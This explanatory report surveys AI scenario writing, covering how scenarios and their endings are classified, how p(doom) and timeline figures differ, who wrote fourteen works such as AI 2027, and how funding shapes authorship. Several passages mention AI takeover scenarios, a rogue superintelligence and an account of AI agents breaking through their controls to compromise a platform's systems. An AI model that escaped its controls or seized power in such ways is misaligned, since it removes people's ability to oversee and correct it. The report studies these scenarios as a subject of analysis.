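# Who writes AI scenarios and how authors' risk views shape their endings

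## What an AI scenario is and what counts as its ending

An AI scenario is a concrete account, usually with dates, of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop and what effects it could have. A typical one begins in the present and moves forward by months or years, describing what AI companies build, how governments react and what happens to everyone else. Its ending is the state of the world when the account stops. Some scenarios end with everyone dead, and others with almost everyone better off. This report covers who writes these scenarios and whether the writers' beliefs about AI predict the endings they write.

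The word "scenario" comes from the theater. Herman Kahn adopted it for his hypothetical stories about war while working at RAND, a US research organization, after Hollywood had dropped it in favor of "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the story that Kahn liked the word because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. They also tried to settle what planners mean by it now by searching the scenario-planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They kept 77 usable definitions out of 405 hits and counted the words. Their composite definition describes a scenario as a plausible story about the future that concerns events outside its users' control and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

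AI scenarios fit this definition imperfectly. Some are published singly, and others are not really sets. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells one story up to a decision in late 2027 and then gives it two endings. This may not matter much, since words about sets and alternatives made up only about a fifth of the vocabulary that Spaniol and Rowland counted. The part about outside events is a bigger problem, because some people who write AI scenarios work, or used to work, at the companies whose conduct they describe. A development that seems external to readers may be part of the product plan of the writer's employer.

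### Forecasts, policy papers and novels

A probability forecast attaches a number to a question with a checkable answer, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by a given date. A scenario describes the steps leading to an outcome, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones help people think through how events could unfold, even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance of happening, and with twenty such steps the chance falls to about 12 percent.

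RAND returned to the subject with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. The review mostly covers surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and trend lines. Scenario analysis gets only a short passage in the appendix, despite its place in the title. The passage reports the case for the method, that a detailed story forces critics to name the step they find implausible, and the case against it, that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both points seem right, but the objection is much more serious for a reader who takes the story as a forecast than for one who uses it to find out where people disagree.

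The quantitative methods are weak too. Nobody can score a forecaster's record on AGI before AGI arrives, and Sarma and colleagues found that few independent teams had tested the influential models. They advise planners to treat forecasts the way defense planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, by picking contingencies that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, and getting ready without first agreeing on the odds. This is sensible, but it leaves the judgment to whoever picks the contingencies. Sarma and colleagues worry about that too, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They want more econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology involved. Their own review has similar limits. It is not systematic, language models drafted most of its prose, and the people thanked for feedback include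 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, though also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of rapid change.

A policy paper can argue for a measure without describing the day it takes effect. A scenario that favors the same measure has to show somebody adopting it, somebody else resisting it, and the world that results.

Scenarios are harder to distinguish from novels, because both tell stories. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists pressures on fiction that have nothing to do with accuracy. Writers have to entertain to earn a living, and filmmakers in particular prefer an AI with a body, which is why so many film AIs are robots. Novelists also face little criticism for getting the future wrong, since few readers expect them to get it right. Scenario authors borrow novelists' methods (the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it engaging), but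 they accept a different kind of accountability. The *AI 2027* team later checked its predictions, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of events at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's.

### What the author is trying to do

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these to predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. The most important distinction for AI scenarios is between predictive ones, which show what their authors expect, and normative or prescriptive ones, which show what their authors recommend or hope for.

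A reader who mistakes a scenario's purpose will misread its ending. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can consistently write a prescriptive scenario in which everyone lives, because the point is to show how that might come about. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. Many scenarios include no such statement, so readers have to infer the purpose from other evidence. Explorative scenarios are even harder to interpret, since their authors may not believe in any one of them more than the others.

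Some scenarios also have more than one ending. A single story has one, but a branching story shares a beginning and then divides, usually at a decision, so that readers can see what the decision changes. In a set of alternatives, the stories may differ from the start, with different assumptions about technology or politics. To compare a branching story or a set with its author's beliefs, a reader needs to know which ending the author considers most likely, and the author may never have said.

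### Six endings

Avin describes the extremes that dominate talk of AI futures: a utopia in which machines cure disease and even aging, a world captured by a ruthless few with robot armies, and a planet that runaway AI has made uninhabitable. Avin also warns against staring at the extremes and calls for maps of the space between them. Six categories cover both:

- Extinction: AI has killed every human being, or has made the planet unlivable for them.
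- AI takeover with survivors: AI systems have lasting control of the world against human wishes, and some or all people live on under them.
- Rule by a small group: a few people, perhaps the leaders of one company or government, use AI that obeys them to hold power that nobody else can contest.
- Managed slowdown: people have deliberately slowed or capped AI development, and they remain in control while the limits hold.
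- Broad prosperity: very capable AI exists, it has not taken over, and most people share in the benefits.
- Stall or ordinary technology: AI stops improving much, or it keeps improving but spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

These categories describe only how a story ends, while other schemes focus on how it gets there. Sarma and colleagues cite one by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury, whose dimensions include how centralized the ownership of AI is and how fast its abilities take off. A fast takeoff can end in extinction or prosperity, so such dimensions can't be used to classify endings.

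Some stories will seem to fit more than one ending. If people live in comfort but AI systems took power against their wishes and cannot be removed, the ending is a takeover with survivors. If everyone is rich but a dozen people control all the AI and nobody can remove them, the ending is rule by a small group. A story that passes through a slowdown and continues into abundance counts as broad prosperity, regardless of the chapter's title.

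Readers would also disagree about how to rank the six endings from worst to best. Extinction is at the bottom on almost any view and broad prosperity is near the top, but a reader who expects AI to cure most diseases may see a stall as a tragedy, while one who expects it to kill everyone would be relieved. The stall is also easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues call it a real possibility and list a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes, but say they do not develop it in detail.

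### Why two p(doom) figures may not be comparable

People who discuss AI risk often summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe. The number is hard to interpret on its own because speakers have different catastrophes, time spans and conditions in mind.

Suppose Ann's p(doom) is 10 percent, by which she means the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100. Bob's is 40 percent, but he means the chance that humans will permanently lose control of the world by 2100 *if* somebody builds AGI before then. Bob also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anybody will build it by that date, and that half of all AI takeovers would leave survivors. Assuming that only AGI could cause extinction, his probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, the same as Ann's.

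Differences in time span can make risk estimates just as misleading to compare. A person who expects AGI around 2060 might put the chance of catastrophe by 2040 near zero and the eventual chance at 50 percent. Some people also assume, without saying so, that nobody will slow down or regulate AI, while others include the chance that somebody will. People can also disagree about the risk itself. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk.

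### Timelines, and the median against the mode

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. Here too, the definition can affect the date more than anything else does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires people to put the machines to work, was 2116. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

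Even with the definition fixed, two people can quote different dates from the same distribution. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster holds these beliefs about AGI:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 14% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 9% | 47% |
| 2030 | 7% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 74% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 88% |
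| After 2050, or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. The median is later than the mode because 46 percent of the probability lies beyond 2030, in a long tail where no single year is likely. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 86 percent chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never.

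Newspapers have confused modal and median forecasts of AGI. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* team's modal year for AGI, which they define as AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, was 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives their medians at the time as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the team published a new model, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the model's output at median settings and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but the right comparison was between his medians, which went from 2028 to the end of 2030. Forecasts can also be conditional. The team's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so an author who expects governments to intervene could accept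 its dates and still expect AGI later.

The gap between "most likely" and "likely" is a bigger problem for endings than for years, because years are all the same length and endings have no standard unit. Suppose an author gives 30 percent to broad prosperity, 20 to extinction, 15 to takeover with survivors, 15 to a stall or ordinary technology, 10 to a managed slowdown and 10 to rule by a small group. The most likely outcome is broad prosperity, so an honest predictive scenario might end happily. Yet this author's p(doom) is 35 percent if doom means extinction or takeover, and 45 percent if it includes rule by a small group. If extinction and takeover are counted as one outcome, as many people count them, that outcome becomes the most likely at 35 percent, and an honest scenario based on the same beliefs ends in catastrophe. The ambiguity goes away only when one outcome is well ahead. If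 the author moved 15 points from prosperity to extinction, extinction would lead under either way of counting.

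## Who wrote the best-known AI scenarios

Nobody keeps a register of AI scenarios, so any list of the best-known ones rests on reputation. Scenario writers' own citations are a reasonable place to start. The team behind *AI 2027* offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, and on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page it names three earlier works that would have qualified. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) describes a single AI system's path to world control. The other two are Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) and *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond's series of essays on AI and the state from the Foundation for American Innovation.

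Six more works belong on almost any list of the best-known scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) established him as a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI was a few years away and that the United States had to build it first. Two chief executives wrote optimistic essays: Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put an extinction story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *AI 2040* (2026), the most recent, describes what the AI Futures Project would like to happen instead of the future it depicted in *AI 2027*.

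Including *AI 2027*, that makes ten well-known scenarios. The table adds four less famous works, three from think tanks or similar institutes and one from a business school, to show who else writes scenarios. These additions make the author pool look more varied than it would if the table listed only the best-known works. "Country" means where the author's organization is based, and a dash means that there is no organization or that the publisher does not describe earlier jobs.

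| Work | Authors | Employer when it appeared | Earlier career | Country | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | Kokotajlo | Center on Long-Term Risk | Philosophy PhD student; AI forecasting | UK | None: stops in 2026 |
| *AI and Leviathan* (2023) | Hammond | Foundation for American Innovation | Policy economist | US | Open: private powers replace the state, and a superintelligence is ready to start |
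| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Aschenbrenner | His own hedge fund | FTX Future Fund; OpenAI | US | Open: a US government project builds AGI |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Amodei | Anthropic | Biophysics; Google; OpenAI | US | Broad prosperity |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) | Clymer | Redwood Research | AI safety nonprofits | US | AI takeover with survivors |
| *A History of the Future* (2025) | Laine | Personal blog | AI safety research | — | No AI takeover |
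| *AI 2027* (2025) | Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland, Dean | AI Futures Project; Alexander volunteered | OpenAI; AI safety and policy groups; psychiatry (Alexander) | US | Two: extinction, or rule by a small group |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Altman | OpenAI | Startup investing at Y Combinator | US | Broad prosperity |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) | Özcan, Juijn, Graabak, Bogerd | Centre for Future Generations | Foresight work (some of the team) | Belgium | Set of five stories with several endings |
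| *AI Pathways* (2025) | Petrini, Erkers | Foresight Institute | — | US | Two: AI kept as a tool, or decentralized progress |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yudkowsky, Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Self-taught theorist; software engineer | US | Extinction |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) | Cass-Beggs, da Mota | Centre for International Governance Innovation (da Mota until October 2025) | OECD foresight; policy research | Canada | Set of five, from a stall to a rogue superintelligence |
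| *AI 2040* (2026) | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | As for *AI 2027*; policy fellowship (Halstead) | US | Broad prosperity after a slowdown |
| *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026) | Snyder | Wharton School; Penn Engineering | Business author | US | Set of four for business leaders |

### Twenty-four authors

Twenty-four people wrote the fourteen works. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of them, and three of his colleagues wrote or co-wrote two each. Going by their main job when their latest scenario appeared, nine were AI safety researchers, nine worked at think tanks or similar institutes, two led AI companies, two were bloggers, one was an investor and one was an academic.

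The safety researchers, in a loose sense of the term, are Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt, Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares. Lifland, Dean and Halstead are mostly forecasters, and would belong in another group if the term covered only people who run experiments on AI models. But they work at a nonprofit that aims to make the arrival of AGI go well, and that is the fact about them most likely to affect the stories they write.

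Listing one job per person also leaves out earlier work. Kokotajlo counts as a safety researcher and Aschenbrenner as an investor, but both used to work at OpenAI. If former staff of the leading AI companies count alongside current ones, the company group grows from two people, Amodei and Altman, to four. All four have worked at OpenAI, where Amodei ran research before co-founding Anthropic. The safety group grows to twelve of the 24 if it includes everyone who has ever done safety research. This adds Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people; Amodei, who co-wrote one of the field's early research agendas; and Laine, who led work on a test of what language models know about themselves.

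Bylines can omit people who contributed text. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2040* includes some of his writing, though less than *AI 2027* does. He and the team left him off the author list partly so that he could discuss the scenario freely on his blog. Counting him would give *AI 2040* seven authors but change none of the totals, since he is already in the pool. Other scenarios may have ghostwriters who are not in the pool.

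Ten of the fourteen works come from organizations in the United States, and one each from Britain, Belgium and Canada. Laine published the remaining one on a personal blog, not through an organization. No organization in Asia, Africa or Latin America produced any of them. Of the 24 authors, 17 work for American organizations. Eight of the ten American works come from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the other two come from Washington (Hammond) and Philadelphia (Scott Snyder). These counts go by place of work, not nationality. Hammond was born in Canada, according to *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany. Both still write about what the US government should do.

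### Careers that explain access or outlook

Kokotajlo wrote AI scenarios before he worked at an AI company. By his account on the AI Futures Project's blog, he left a philosophy PhD for AI Impacts, a small group that studies AI forecasting, and then went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing the worst possible futures. There he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, the most admired early AI scenario, for an event called the Vignettes Workshop. The center wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, continued it into 2023, and repeated the process for later years. In the introduction, he complained that most stories start from a chosen ending and work backward. He meant to keep going until he reached extinction, utopia or something else, but the version he published in 2021 stopped at 2026, before reaching an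 ending.

OpenAI later employed him to do scenario planning. He has said that he quit because he no longer expected the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. *AI 2027* therefore has a lead author who had worked inside a frontier company and left with a low opinion of how it would act under pressure. A reader can take his experience as a reason to trust the scenario and his opinion as a possible source of bias, though it's hard to get that experience without the risk of bias.

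Aschenbrenner's path was faster. Goldman (2025) traced it for *Fortune* in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and co-founded its chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. That network led him to the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Avital Balwit, now Amodei's chief of staff, was a colleague on the fund's small team. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says that the document was a routine brainstorming paper and that the real reason was a memo criticizing the company's security, which OpenAI denies.

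Two months later Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and launched a hedge fund of the same name. A former colleague told Goldman that he had previewed the essay's themes in a talk to OpenAI staff. A longtime AI governance expert said Aschenbrenner took what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. If that's right, the essay is better evidence of what a few hundred people in San Francisco believed in 2024 than of how many people had reached the same conclusion independently.

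Clymer's story is close to his day job. According to METR's *Josh Clymer* page, he did threat modeling, the study of how AI could cause catastrophic harm, at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. MATS's *Joshua Clymer* page lists him at Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Someone whose job is to think about how AI could seize control will have better material for a takeover story than most novelists, but less practice imagining how AI might fail to take over.

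The optimists' work also reflects their careers. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and *Machines of Loving Grace* starts with biology and medicine, where its claims are most confident. Altman ran the startup incubator Y Combinator before OpenAI. Both write about the effects of a product their companies sell.

Hammond is the best example of how an author's profession can shape what he worries about. He is an economist at a think tank that tries to connect Silicon Valley with Washington, and his scenario is about transaction costs, the expense of bargaining, monitoring and enforcing rules. As AI cuts these costs for private organizations, slow governments lose their functions one at a time. Automated lawsuits overwhelm the courts, neighborhoods buy their own drones, and by the 2040s some cities have become company towns. Making AI obey gets easier as models grow. The danger comes at the end,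 around 2045, when engineers in a private city in California are about to switch on a superintelligence and no government is strong enough to stop them. A safety researcher would probably have focused on the technical problem of making AI obey and said little about failing government agencies.

Some of the authors have also shared employers. Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, works at Redwood, as Clymer did when he published his story. Dean and Halstead both held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Seven of the fourteen works have at least one author who had worked at OpenAI, MIRI or Redwood by the time the work appeared. These ties don't imply that anyone told anyone else what to write, but they make the seven scenarios weaker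 evidence than seven by people who had never met.

### Weighting the works by readership

We can learn something about who writes scenarios from a count that gives a two-week-old business article the same weight as a bestselling book, but very little about what people read. There is no common measure of readership for essays, books and websites, but there are clues.

Three works form a top tier, with evidence of readers at or near the top of government or among the general public. Axios' *First look* at *AI 2040* (2026) mentions that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Goldman reports that Ivanka Trump praised *Situational Awareness*, that national security officials passed it around, and that technology founders and investors shared it eagerly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that his first reaction had been "Oh man,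 another one", and that after reading it he expected somebody in national security to demand action. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a *New York Times* bestseller.

The middle tier consists of works that journalists covered or other scenario writers picked up. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the magazine Asterisk had Kokotajlo grade his 2021 essay. Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" in a data center appears in Alexander's writing and in a Canadian national security report. Altman's essay drew press coverage, Axios covered *AI 2040*, and the AI Futures Project endorsed the scenarios by Clymer, Laine and Hammond. The Brussels think-tank work belongs in this tier because the Canadian one cites it, and the Canadian one belongs because a government department co-hosted the workshop behind it. *AI Pathways* and Snyder's article are in the bottom tier.

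Readership tends to be very unequal, so suppose that a work in the top tier counts ten times as much as one in the bottom tier, and a work in the middle counts three times as much. Assigning each work to the group that most of its authors belong to gives these shares:

| Group | Authors | Works | Share of works | Share weighted by readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 9 | 5 | 36% | 49% |
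| Think tanks and institutes | 9 | 4 | 29% | 17% |
| AI company chiefs | 2 | 2 | 14% | 10% |
| Investor | 1 | 1 | 7% | 17% |
| Bloggers | 2 | 1 | 7% | 5% |
| Academic | 1 | 1 | 7% | 2% |

Safety researchers wrote about half of the best-known works, compared with about a third of all works, while the think tanks' share falls from more than a quarter to a sixth. The American share rises from 71 to 80 percent. The share of works with a current or former OpenAI employee among the authors rises from 36 to 49 percent, and the share with a link to OpenAI, MIRI or Redwood rises from 50 to 71 percent.

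The weights of ten, three and one are made up, and a few placements are debatable. Amodei and Altman are the most likely to be placed too low, since each runs one of the most closely watched companies in the world. Moving both to the top tier would raise the company chiefs to 27 percent and lower the safety researchers to 40 percent. Think tanks would fall further, to 14 percent. Keeping the original tiers but using weights of three, two and one gives safety researchers 41 percent and think tanks 24 percent. The size of the shift depends on the weights, but safety researchers gain and think tanks lose in all these versions.

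People probably read these works partly because the writers were insiders. Axios introduces Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher, and so does nearly everyone else. Investors told Goldman that they valued Aschenbrenner as an insider building a fund around his own view. A scenario by a former OpenAI employee would get more attention than an equally good one by a civil servant in Ottawa. The weighted count therefore reflects readers' preferences as well as writers' professions.

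### Where the concentration weakens

Duncan Cass-Beggs worked on public policy for more than 25 years and headed strategic foresight at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, before moving to the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), which he wrote with da Mota, builds on a one-day workshop in Ottawa that the center ran with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

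Unlike Kokotajlo, who asked what was most likely to happen next, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one, progress stalls, which they consider unlikely but include to mark the edge of the range. In another, advanced AI short of AGI is mostly controllable but leaves society fragile. The other three involve superintelligence, with several controllable systems, a single controllable one, or at least one that nobody can control.

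The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels took a similar approach in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. In the first, "The Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, and the scenario then splits into two branches. In one, a last giant training run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and fairly boring. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival company releases a comparable model to the public, a research collective removes its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions in a wave of cyberattacks. Europe has a role in this scenario, investing while American money dries up, but it rarely has one in scenarios from Berkeley.

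These authors have different careers from the better-known group, but the two groups are connected. The Centre for Future Generations says it exchanged informal feedback with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project thanks Daan Juijn, one of the four authors, for reviewing its draft. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027*, Clymer and the Brussels scenarios as examples of the genre. They also recommend preventing any actor from building AGI or superintelligence until the risk is found tolerable through a legitimate process, a position many safety researchers would support. Think tanks seem to add more variety in outcomes than in ideas about what could go wrong.

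*AI Pathways* has a similar mixture. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, to detail two futures that people mention more often than they describe. One relies on powerful AI tools that cannot act much on their own, and the other, called d/acc, relies on decentralized technology and better defenses. The people they interviewed include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also a vaccine entrepreneur, a neuroscientist and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The cryptocurrency and open-source contributors overlap least with the rest of the table.

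Snyder has the weakest ties to the other authors. He is a senior fellow at Wharton and an adjunct professor of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, so he is only loosely an academic. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) is written for business leaders. It begins with six months of conflicting news, including an incident in which AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Business leaders have to decide what to buy and whom to hire without knowing which story will turn out to be true, so four scenarios are more useful to them than a single best guess.

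The only investor in the table, Aschenbrenner, stood to lose money if he was wrong, but he was not an independent source. He had left OpenAI two months before he published, and he hired Carl Shulman, a forecaster with long ties to AI safety, as his fund's director of research. His stake did set him apart from some safety researchers, who told Goldman that they felt betrayed because he had turned their case for caution into a pitch to investors and a call to beat China. Aschenbrenner agrees with much of the safety community about how fast AI will improve but disagrees with many of its members about what that implies.

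### The scenarios that nobody famous read

These figures all describe famous scenarios, which tend to have good prose, good timing and well-connected authors. Scenarios that lacked these are much harder to find. Goldman notes that long essays on AI risk and strategy appear every year, but most are forgotten after a short debate on forums such as LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded.

A few less famous scenarios show that the missing works could raise or lower the counts. Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower path than *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, and ends with China in command of an aligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo told him that this ending was plausible, and perhaps even the single most likely one, but that he worried about much worse outcomes. *A Medium Scenario*, posted on the same kind of forum, opens in December 1972 with the last astronauts leaving the Moon, and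 its narrator says that nobody will ever walk on another world again. If most unread scenarios are forum posts like these, a full count might include an even larger share of people from AI safety circles.

Institutions also produce many scenarios, but these rarely go viral. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's examples include work by the OECD and by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury, neither of which is in the table. Consultancies, armed forces and ministries write scenarios that they never publish. If these make up most of the works missing from the table, safety researchers are a small minority of AI scenario writers and dominate only the scenarios that the public reads.

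## How funding, reviewers and prizes affect who writes scenarios

Anyone can post a short AI scenario for free, but a long, well-researched one takes a motive, months of paid time, technical knowledge, people to criticize the drafts, and a place where readers will find it. People in AI safety have an advantage in each of these, though it is much bigger in some than in others.

### Motive, time and knowledge

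Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team saw people predicting an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and wanted to work it out. People who already take a takeover seriously are the most likely to have that motive. Somebody who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy has less to dramatize and feels less urgency. There are exceptions, such as Lunt, who called the scenario's predictions way off in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and published a rival set, partly for the pleasure of gloating at Christmas 2027.

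The people who know most about AI companies often can't publish what they think. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI, and the promised sequel to *What 2026 looks like* had to wait until he left. This favors former employees, and also chief executives, who have more say over what their companies let them publish.

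Time is probably the biggest obstacle to writing a scenario. *AI 2027* had three people, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, working full-time for at least its last nine months. That is at least 27 person-months, not counting Dean's part-time help or the first draft, which Lifland wrote mostly alone in early 2024. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its five scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. A nurse who wanted to write a scenario couldn't take that long off work, and a university economist would have trouble justifying so long without journal articles.

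Technical knowledge is easier to get, because much of it is public. The Centre for Future Generations, based in Brussels, drew on the research group Epoch AI for trends in computing power and on Stanford's AI Index for effects on society. But some of what goes into a scenario is never published, and rumors are easier to collect in Berkeley, where the AI Futures Project is based, than in Brussels. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) listed "industry rumors" and conversations with experts among its inputs, along with spreadsheets and trend lines. It also learned from dozens of rounds of a four-hour tabletop exercise in which players act as the US president, China or the head of a leading AI company. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

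### Who pays for the time

One funder supports several of the organizations behind the best-known scenarios. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of "recommenders" estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and software combines their judgments into proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding for 2025. Five of the recipients employed authors of the fourteen works in the previous section's table when those works appeared:

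| Organization | Scenario | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | $1,607,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | *AI and Leviathan* | $777,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | *What 2026 looks like* | $200,000 |
| Foresight Institute | *AI Pathways* | $175,000 |

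Together they account for about $4.8 million, or 14 percent of the round. All of it is general support, so none of these figures is the cost of a scenario. The Center on Long-Term Risk's scenario was already four years old by then. MIRI can collect $1.39 million of its grant only if other donors also contribute.

The AI Futures Project received most of this money after *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made it famous. By September, it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The fund's total comes to about $2 million with a $500,000 matching pledge and an earlier $95,000 advance. The project now describes its main funders as the fund and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't name, so two people may supply most of its budget. Its funding appeal had cited about a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website, which suggests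 that a successful scenario helps pay for the next one.

Donors mostly affect scenarios before anyone writes them, by choosing who gets a salary to think about AI futures. The evidence here doesn't show that a donor asked for a particular ending, and the recipients disagree with one another. The Foresight Institute promotes emerging technologies, while MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

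Some of the people who advise on those choices also write or review scenarios. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, were two of the six recommenders on the fund's main track, which proposed $1.53 million of the AI Futures Project's $2.04 million. Bourgon had reviewed a draft of *AI 2027*, as had the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender on the fund's freedom track. Although these ties look uncomfortably close, the main track proposed only $46,000 for MIRI and the freedom track proposed the rest, which is roughly what one would expect if Soares and Bourgon had recused themselves. Reviewing a draft also helps a recommender judge whether a team deserves funding.

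A third track, concerned with fairness, proposed nothing for any of the five organizations. This is weak evidence of how its recommenders viewed these groups, because they proposed only $1.8 million in total, against about $15 million from the main track and $14 million from the freedom track, and most applicants got nothing from them. But if the fairness track had controlled the whole budget, the scenario groups might have had to look for other funding.

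Other groups have less money and similar donors. Convergence Analysis, a nine-person think tank that studies AI scenarios, had a budget of $950,000 in 2024 and raised about $800,000. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists, of the money raised, $357,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and $87,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In March 2025, Convergence Analysis expected to run out of money in June and wanted to hire a fundraiser to seek donors beyond the usual ones in effective altruism and existential risk.

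Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, matters more for the research that scenario writers draw on. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Coefficient Giving grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has also endorsed Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, and recommends it to donors, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025).

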